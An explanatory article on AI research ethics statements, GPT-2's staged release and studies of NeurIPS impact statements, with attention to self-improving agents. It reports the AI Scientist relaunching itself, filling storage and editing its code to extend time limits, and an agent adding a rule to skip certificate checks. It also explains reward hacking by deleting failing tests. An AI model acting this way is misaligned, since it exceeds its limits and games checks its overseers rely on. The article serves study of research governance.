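# How AI research ethics statements weigh benefits against risks in work on self-improving systems

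## What an ethics statement is, and what counts as a self-improving system

An ethics statement is the part of a research paper in which the authors discuss the good and harm their work might do and the precautions they took. Conferences also call it an impact statement, broader impact statement or safety statement. Papers on AI systems that improve themselves sometimes weigh the benefits against the risks in a single sentence. For example, the 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, includes a sentence stating that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks.

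To judge whether such a sentence is justified, a reader would want to know who gains and how much, and how somebody could be harmed. The reader would also want to know how much of the benefit or harm depends on this particular paper, since another group might publish the same idea a month later. A reader might also ask whether anyone outside the author list had checked the answer. Whether there was such a check depends largely on where the paper is published.

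### What the conferences ask for

Machine learning researchers publish much of their leading work at three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Only ICML requires an ethics statement in prose. For its 2026 meeting, it required authors to describe the potential broader impact of their work, including ethical aspects and future societal consequences, in a separate section at the end of the paper. If the implications are the familiar ones that come with advancing the field, authors may copy two stock sentences word for word. In the second, they state that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML reminds authors that this text will be visible if a reviewer later flags the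 paper.

NeurIPS (2026) requires main-track authors to complete a paper checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) introduced after consulting dozens of researchers. On the NeurIPS template, authors answer each item "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "No" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors don't need a "broader impacts" section, but they should consider negative societal impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, which leaves less room for results, whereas ICML and ICLR exempt their statements from the page limit.

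ICLR's guidelines for its 2027 meeting recommend an ethics statement of at most one page where authors feel that their work raises questions under the conference's Code of Ethics. Possible topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". Authors who see no ethical issue can leave the statement out. The 2026 guidelines used the same wording. ICLR does require authors to read and acknowledge the Code and to add a statement on their use of AI.

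ICML's *Research Ethics*, the conference's standards for authors, limits authors' duty to consider risks to those directly associated with the methods, the application or the data. Risks from general-purpose methods that people apply in unforeseeable or speculative ways may fall outside the reasonable scope of a paper. A self-improving coding agent is a highly general-purpose method, so its authors could plausibly claim this exemption for most of what worries critics. The categories that ICML gives reviewers for flagging a paper cover discrimination, harmful applications such as weapons, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance and research integrity. None mentions loss of human control over a system or the acceleration of AI development, so a reviewer worried about either would have to file the concern under harmful applications or "Other". Under the broader NeurIPS code,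 contributors should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could harm, injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse.

### Who reads the statement, and what they can do about it

Ordinary reviewers read the ethics statement first. At NeurIPS, they and the area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers) use the checklist answers as one factor in their evaluation. The conference publishes the final answers with the paper. ICML asks on its review form whether the authors have adequately discussed potential negative societal impact. It reserves its two highest grades for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and gives unaddressed ones as an example of what could earn the lowest grade. So a thin statement can lower a paper's score, at least if a reviewer cares about it. Both conferences tell reviewers to reward authors for being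 open about possible harms.

If a reviewer or area chair flags a paper, it goes to a separate ethics review. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and recommend mitigations that the authors could add in revision. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but the program chairs, who run paper selection, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, regardless of scientific quality. ICML has the same rule. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare and limited to gross violations, and that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. ICLR encourages reviewers to raise potential violations of its Code, but does not state in its author guidelines whether a violation leads to rejection.

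This review process has two limits. First, outsiders see little of it. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper, so for many papers nobody outside the process can tell whether reviewers challenged the statement. Second, the review may come too late to keep a method out of circulation. All three conferences allow authors to post a preprint before review, so the paper and its code may have been public for weeks by the time an ethics reviewer reads the submission in July. Advice at that stage can still improve the wording or add a safeguard to the final version.

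The NeurIPS code also contains two guidelines on release that can conflict. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. They should also disclose enough for others to reproduce their results. NeurIPS does not require authors to publish source code, so they can in principle follow both guidelines. But if a paper describes a self-improving agent in enough detail to reproduce the results, readers can also use that description to build the agent.

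### Three things called self-improvement

The idea is older than language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change raised its expected utility. Systems built on language models offer no such proofs and typically try a change and keep it if a score goes up.

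In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide today's agents into a model and a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, memory, tools and code that decides what happens next. A system can improve by changing either one. Automating AI research is also called self-improvement.

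Rewriting the scaffold is the easiest to picture. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, had an agent play the same text adventure game over and over, with the game reset to its starting position each time. After every attempt a second agent, the Evolver, read the transcript and proposed new versions of the player's setup. It could rewrite the instructions (adding a rule against walking in circles, say), record which actions had earned points, adjust settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and change the routines for consulting the memory. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout. To pick a setup $\chi$ for the next attempt, the program chose the one with the highest value of

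$$\hat{\mu}(\chi) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1 + n(\chi)}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}(\chi)$ is the average score of that setup so far, $n(\chi)$ the number of times it has played, $N$ the number of attempts completed and $\beta$ a constant that sets how much to favour untried versions. The previous setup stays among the candidates, so if a new one does badly, its average drops and the program can fall back on the old one. He and colleagues report that this was the only method they tried that won any of the games; it won two.

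Some of the rival agents in the comparison took the alternative approach of changing the weights. They used online reinforcement learning, in which the training program adjusts the model after each attempt according to the points scored. EvoTest beat this by 57%. The paper's explanation is that most moves in these games earn nothing, so a single attempt gives the training program very little information, whereas the Evolver can read in the transcript that the player kept walking into a wall.

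Scaffold changes and weight changes carry different risks. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable, since they spread a gain across many tasks. A person can read a new prompt or a changed line of code and undo it, but nobody can read a change in billions of weights that way. Developers have to test for its effects, including effects on behaviour they did not mean to change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety.

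A scaffold change may persist even when people could reverse it, because someone has to look for it first. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website's certificate is valid. A person could have deleted the instruction, but later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

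Automating research is different because the system need not change itself. Suppose that an agent reads the logs of a training run, proposes a better training recipe, tests it on a small model and passes the result to engineers, who use it to train the next large model. The agent stays the same, and the improvement appears in the new model. The agent might misbehave on somebody's computer, but the main worry is that stronger models will arrive sooner, perhaps faster than anyone can test them. Confining the agent does little about that, since its results are meant to be used elsewhere.

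Not all of this is *recursive* self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the system that makes the next improvement. For Pu and colleagues, a system qualifies if it can revise the mechanism that governs its future updates and then use the revised version. They break the process into four stages (diagnosing a limitation, generating a revision, evaluating it, putting it into effect) and ask whether the system also applies those stages to the updating mechanism itself. A system can qualify even if a person approves the changes. EvoTest does not meet this test because its Evolver rewrites the player's setup but not its own procedure, while Hyperagents at least has the right structure.

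Calling a system "self-improving" does not guarantee that it improves. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two published methods whose agents simply write notes to themselves after each task. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, the better method raised the average success rate by 1.5 percentage points over three runs, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.23$). When the tasks were shuffled instead of running in their default order, roughly from easy to hard, the agent did 4.5 points worse than the version without notes. Some of the notes recommended actions that the browser-only environment did not allow. If a claim that benefits outweigh risks depends on a performance gain, that gain has to be real, and many papers in this area report only a single run.

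### The vocabulary of the statements

A result is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. As further reading, NeurIPS points authors to a paper on drug discovery, where software that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it can also help someone who wants a poison. For coding agents, the obvious example is security, since an agent that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit.

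A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits what running code can reach. It might have no internet connection, or no access to files outside one folder. A good sandbox protects other computers only while the experiment runs. Behavior such as skipping certificate checks would start to matter once somebody uses the finished agent outside the sandbox.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the score is the share of tests that a program passes, an agent can raise it by deleting failing tests. Self-improvement makes this more serious because versions are selected by their scores, so a trick that works is passed on to the next version. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally judged correctness fell. They add that if a system can also revise its own evaluation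 criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the evaluation measures.

Authors repeatedly use four arguments to explain why work of this kind was worth doing. The limited-scope argument is that the system studied is too weak or too confined to do serious harm. The early-observation argument is that it is better to find faults in today's weaker systems than in later, stronger ones. The safety-use argument is that people can use the same self-improvement method to make AI safer. The replaceability argument is that others would soon do the same work, so abstaining changes little.

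## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. GPT-2 only wrote text and could not revise its own code or run experiments, but this was the first prominent case in which a stated risk delayed a language model's release. Much of the dispute that followed was about the replaceability argument, since other groups could build what OpenAI was withholding.

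### What OpenAI withheld and why

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. In its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI expected the benefits to include writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, and it did not quantify either the benefits or the risks.

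OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected the delay to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

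In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2, publishing successively larger versions and assessing the effects after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the sequence, and Synced (2019) reported the last step on 5 November.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
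| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | First version of the report, template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI let four research partners study the larger versions before their public release: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They worked under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

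### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In its November post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had sorted possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as those backed by states. To look for misuse, the team watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing spam and phishing but nobody writing code for either, and concluded that threats from the less skilled tiers were less immediate than they had thought.

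This is fairly weak evidence about the full model. The team acknowledged that it could not see what the top tier was doing. Until August the public had only the two smallest versions, so there was little to learn from the forums about how people would use the largest one. These observations also can't show whether misuse was rare because the delay worked or because the danger was always small.

OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last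 two scores as a reason to release the full model, because the 774-million version was already public.

That reasoning is sound for a single release. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last public one, a developer can always use it to justify the next release, even if the final model is far more dangerous than the first. Someone therefore has to track the total increase in danger across releases.

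OpenAI also had difficulty with detection. Its best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. Suppose, for example, that 1 in 100 posts on a website is machine-written and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five of every six flagged posts would be false alarms. OpenAI concluded that platforms would need other signals as well, such as how fast an account posts.

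### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed Gokaslan for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and report that the students wanted to show that partial publication was futile, because if they could easily replicate the model, so could a malicious actor. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

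OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the full model would buy time, and for about six months nobody put a full-sized replica on the internet, so the students' release in August does not show that withholding was futile from the start. After that, there was much less to protect. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could rebuild the model whatever OpenAI did, and in November OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, which was mainly what the delay provided in its last two months or so.

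Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, OpenAI also did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and that even afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far the replications had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to each other before publishing. Without such contact, it is hard to check whether others will do the same work anyway.

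### The objections

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics working on language had reacted largely negatively, saying the model was nothing special and that the company had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. In a tweet that Packt Hub collected, the researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because withholding good work made it look more important and let the company talk about saving the world.

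OpenAI's defence was that it had carried out the experiment, revisiting the decision after six months as it had announced. It published findings over nine months and then released the full model, which was far more than a publicity stunt would have required, although the company still got its headlines in February. The attention may also have harmed security, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media coverage of the first release.

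The complaint about reproducibility was harder to answer. Anima Anandkumar, whom Packt Hub also quoted, told OpenAI that it was thwarting reproducibility and scientific endeavour. OpenAI's paper, the smaller models, the sample outputs and, from May, part of the training text let outsiders study how the model wrote. But they could not check the full model's headline results before November unless they were partners or could afford to train their own model.

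Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. When his team published a comparable model, CTRL, he argued that the models did pose dangers, and that researchers therefore needed more openness to build defences. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made a similar case for Grover, a model they designed to generate fake news. They found that Grover was the best detector of its own output, and concluded that releasing generators helps defenders.

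OpenAI's tests suggested that much of the defensive benefit of releasing GPT-2's weights was available without giving everybody the generator. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed a detector of equivalent size based on GPT-2. Defenders could train it on samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May without the weights. The company nevertheless cited detection research as a reason for releasing the full weights in November.

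OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that weighing the misuse of released models was the only sustainable path for AI research.

### Proposals for publication norms

OpenAI wanted other organisations to take up the question. In March 2019 it co-hosted a discussion with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, and in June the two began a project on publication norms that covered staged release and internal review before publication. Solaiman and colleagues report that some members were already trying out processes built on the project, citing Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL. NeurIPS took a different route in 2020, when it began to require broader impact statements.

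One weakness of OpenAI's experiment was that the company chose who could examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their early access if they reported something unflattering.

Others saw access through an interface as an alternative to releasing the weights. OpenAI had already given some partners an interface for requesting text from GPT-2, and in 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only in this way. A developer that runs an interface can monitor requests and cut off users who abuse the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train them further, as the Middlebury researchers did with extremist material, and the developer cannot take them back. However, outsiders who have access only through an interface cannot inspect the model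 directly.

A hosted interface protects against misuse only while the model's weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted version in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

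Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after warning the maker. They asked whether those arguments also applied to AI.

For any piece of research, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much publication adds to what attackers could do and how much it adds to what defenders could do. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the idea anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the research but not to produce it. Code is especially useful to less skilled people, trained weights to people who can't afford the training, and a strong scientific insight to experts who had narrowly missed it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will now work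 on it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of computers through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

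Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI more often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are hard to fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection offers limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector, and checking every call would mean surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure that fraction, and they left out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

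They also reject the replaceability argument, at least where it concerns other researchers. They say researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what their own paper adds. In May, by contrast, OpenAI had counted the likelihood of replication by others among its grounds for releasing the second model. The rule is attractive because if every group publishes on the assumption that the next one will, everybody publishes, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did. But it works only if enough groups follow it, and a full-sized replica appeared on the internet despite Leahy's restraint.

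Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggest extending their framework to accidents, where the fault lies in the technology and developers may be able to fix it before publishing. This extension matters more for systems that run their own code.

### The AI Scientist and its disclosure rule

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academic researchers, is such a system. It proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs experiments, and writes a paper on the results. It is a scaffold that runs on other companies' language models, so its developers had no weights of their own to withhold, and the code was the main thing they could release.

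*The AI Scientist* (2024) warns in its ethics section that people could use the system to flood conferences with submissions and overwhelm reviewers. The paper's own figures make this plausible: in one set of runs on language modelling, the system produced 23 complete papers for about $10 with the cheapest model, less than 50 cents each. These papers were not good, and *The AI Scientist* advises readers not to take the system's findings at face value, but reviewers would still have to read such submissions. It concludes that papers or reviews substantially written by AI "must be marked as such". It also warns that a future version with access to an automated laboratory might create dangerous viruses or poisons without its overseer intending it.

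The same paper describes problems that occurred when the developers ran the system on their own computers with minimal sandboxing. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes kept growing until a person stepped in. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of copies of its work. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The developers published the code and recommended strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and storage limits.

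Lu, Lu and colleagues were more careful when they tested the system on human reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) reports that they submitted three papers by a later version to a 2025 ICLR workshop, with permission from the conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board. The reviewers knew that some of their 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions. The team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-written paper, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on standards. Their position on disclosure had also become less firm. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), they still called for transparency but left open whether reviewers should first judge a paper on its merits, to avoid bias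 against AI-written work.

The AI Scientist project made an ethical concern a binding term of release. Its public code repository carries the AI Scientist Source Code License, an adaptation of the Responsible AI License. The licence requires anyone who uses the code to clearly and prominently disclose the use of AI in any resulting scientific manuscript.

The disclosure term is narrow, though. A licence on code does not bind someone who builds a similar system from the published description. To enforce the term, the developers would first have to notice an unlabelled machine-written paper, and OpenAI had already found with GPT-2 that machine-written text is hard to identify reliably. Disclosure also does little to limit the number of papers, since a user could submit a hundred properly labelled ones. The 2024 paper recommended sandboxing but did not require it, although the lack of it had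 caused the only harm the developers had seen.

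## The NeurIPS broader impact requirement of 2020

OpenAI chose to weigh the risks of releasing GPT-2, but in early 2020 NeurIPS began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. The statement had to cover the work's ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, good and bad. NeurIPS dropped the rule after one year, but by then authors had published almost 1,900 statements, on topics ranging from optimisation theory to healthcare. Several groups of researchers have since counted and read them.

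### Why NeurIPS introduced the rule, and why it dropped it

The organisers argued that machine learning was increasingly affecting society, so researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. The requirement closely resembled a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who wanted peer reviewers to expect authors to discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their work.

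Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compare the rule with older forms of oversight. Institutional review boards examine research on human subjects before it begins, but look mainly at direct effects on those subjects. Funding bodies ask early about effects on society, but mostly about benefits. NeurIPS asked about both harms and benefits in almost every kind of research, but only when authors submitted a paper, after finishing the work.

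The statement did not count towards the page limit, and for very theoretical work, authors could write that it was not applicable. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, call the official instructions sparse and conflicting. The conference's FAQ page promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, yet the call for papers, reproduced in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality. Both could be true, since research can be harmful even if the statement about it is excellent, but authors had to work that out themselves.

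The NeurIPS 2021 program chairs reviewed the rule using an author survey and a workshop, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They replaced the compulsory section with a paper checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. NeurIPS presented the checklist as a consolidation of the 2020 effort, but authors could now leave the statement out. Any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page to make room for it, but authors could use that page for more results instead.

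Far fewer authors wrote a statement in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 33%. About 90% of the 2020 papers had contained a real attempt at one. The two figures come from different methods, and the search could have missed statements that used other words, although Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the remaining papers and found none. The difference is probably too large for method alone to explain. It suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote about societal impact because they had to, or because the statement did not count toward the page limit.

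### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide whether the authors had opted out. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs, including 45 ambiguous cases. Some opt-out statements consisted of the words "Not applicable".

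| Main field of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theorists were allowed to opt out, but three-quarters of them did not. The opt-out rate varied little by employer. It was 11% for papers with only academic authors, 9% for mixed teams and 7% for papers from industry alone, though the last figure represents just eight papers. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that companies might press their researchers to play down risks. The opt-out rates cannot show whether this happened, because an author can write a statement and still omit a risk that would embarrass an employer.

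Most statements were about a paragraph long, with a median of 138 words. The longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, had 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had joined mainly to do that analysis. The format therefore left room for serious work if a team had the staff for it.

To compare benefits with harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 80% of statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one. The team called this a crude proxy. A sentence saying that a method could help doctors, for example, describes a benefit without using any synonym of "positive". Ashurst and colleagues give these counts only for the whole collection,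 so the counts don't show whether company researchers or theorists wrote less about harm than others did.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements instead. The first author sorted passages into themes, the co-authors met regularly to question the sorting, and the team stopped when further statements added little new. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment came up in 10%, and jobs and the media in about 6% each. Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without saying who would benefit. None of the eleven themes is about people losing control of an AI system or about AI research speeding up, although in 2020 few authors would have had reason to raise either.

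Some authors described only benefits, and some said explicitly that their work had no negative effects. Others listed benefits and then added a short caveat. One team ended by noting that any reinforcement learning method, including its own, might have military uses.

Another team argued that its paper was unlikely to help anyone misuse available technology, because it improved an existing method without introducing a radically new capability. This resembles the replaceability argument and has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about small steps with GPT-2.

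### Who authors held responsible in 2021

Liu and colleagues read a random 30% of the 2021 statements, or 231, to see whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms they named. Many authors placed the danger outside their own work. In 14% of statements, they described malicious users who might make deepfakes or spy on people. In 18%, they warned about applying the method to tasks or conditions it was not designed for. In another 8%, they wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact.

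Authors proposed a precaution in just 26 of the 231 statements and carried one out in only five. One of the five teams worried about the energy needed to train large models, so it supplied an approximation that needs much less computing. By contrast, another team feared that people might use its algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities. It wrote that nobody should be able to use the method for harmful purposes, but did not explain how to prevent this.

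When authors did assign responsibility, they often gave it to people who would apply the method, urging them to take "caution" or "care". Others left the problem to future research or to their whole subfield. One team working on clustering, for example, acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems, but said it did not expect its work to add new harms.

Some ethics reviewers accepted this reasoning. In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues examined, the reviewer attributed the problem to a wider field. One wrote that the possible misuse of image generators did not seem unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance. Other reviewers agreed that the problem was general but still asked the authors to say how it applied to their work. Their response seems better, because no author can add a safeguard for a whole subfield.

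Authors discussed positive impacts in 36% of the statements, although NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. Only two teams claimed that the benefits outweighed the harms, so the similar claim in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper would have been unusual in 2021. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes this claim provide evidence for it. They also criticise authors who mention a grave harm, such as help with chemical weapons, without explaining why the benefits outweigh it.

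### Predictions and results

Before these studies appeared, Prunkl and colleagues drew on experience with review boards and funders to predict the possible benefits and problems of a broader impact rule. They hoped above all that researchers, who know the limits of their own methods, would notice dangers while policymakers still had time to respond. But authors mostly named harms that people in the field were already discussing, and only 10% of the statements in Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample indicated when an effect might occur. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, stress that predicting failures and harms is difficult. None of the large studies tested Prunkl and colleagues' hope by checking whether authors had foreseen a harm that later happened.

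Prunkl and colleagues also hoped that researchers would act by developing remedies or changing direction. The five precautions in the 2021 sample are the only direct evidence of this in the statements, and those researchers might have taken them anyway.

The idea that the rule would make people reflect has more support. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Some respondents who supported the rule valued the thinking more than the written statement.

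One hope was that authors would consult people in other disciplines, and 16% of respondents had sought outside help. The statements also showed which risks people in the field recognised. Prunkl and colleagues had counted this as a possible benefit for coordination.

Prunkl and colleagues were right to expect low-quality statements. The vast majority of surveyed authors spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half spent less than one. They had little reason to spend longer because a better statement hardly improved a paper's chances of acceptance. Prunkl and colleagues also feared that researchers would come to think an adequate ethical assessment was easy. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the many very short statements are evidence of this, but the inference is weak because two sentences may be enough for a paper that proves convergence rates.

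Prunkl and colleagues also expected some resentment, and the survey respondents called the task a "burden" and treated it with "nonchalance". With only 50 respondents, the survey is weak evidence of what the thousands of people who submitted papers thought. There was some backlash on social media, but the statements are not enough to show whether the rule polarised researchers. The studies also did not test whether readers gained a false sense of security, which would require asking readers.

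The last danger was that the rule could imply that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is a formality to complete at the end. The second worry fits Nanayakkara and colleagues' view that authors most likely wrote their statements late in the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already well advanced. The British research funder UKRI had already dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

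### How often ethics review changed a paper

NeurIPS started its ethics review in 2020, the same year as the statements. It recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who examined papers only if a technical reviewer had flagged an ethical concern and the technical reviews were strong. Of 9,467 submissions, 13 qualified. The program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), said they rejected four of these for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition of changes, such as rewriting the statement or removing a problematic dataset. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, but the chairs' account suggests that it had already done so.

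In 2021 the organisers decided that ethics review should educate authors, so they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if its technical reviews were weak. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. They accepted eight others conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared.

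Many of the papers flagged in 2021 would have failed on technical grounds anyway, so the fall from four rejections to one does not prove that the chairs had become more lenient. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all papers, but this difference does not establish how much ethical concerns mattered, because some reviewers had misused the flag on papers they thought were badly presented.

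A paper's chance of receiving an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than the $23 \times 22 / 882 \approx 0.6$ papers expected if the committees had flagged at random, but each committee still didn't flag roughly six in seven of the papers the other flagged.

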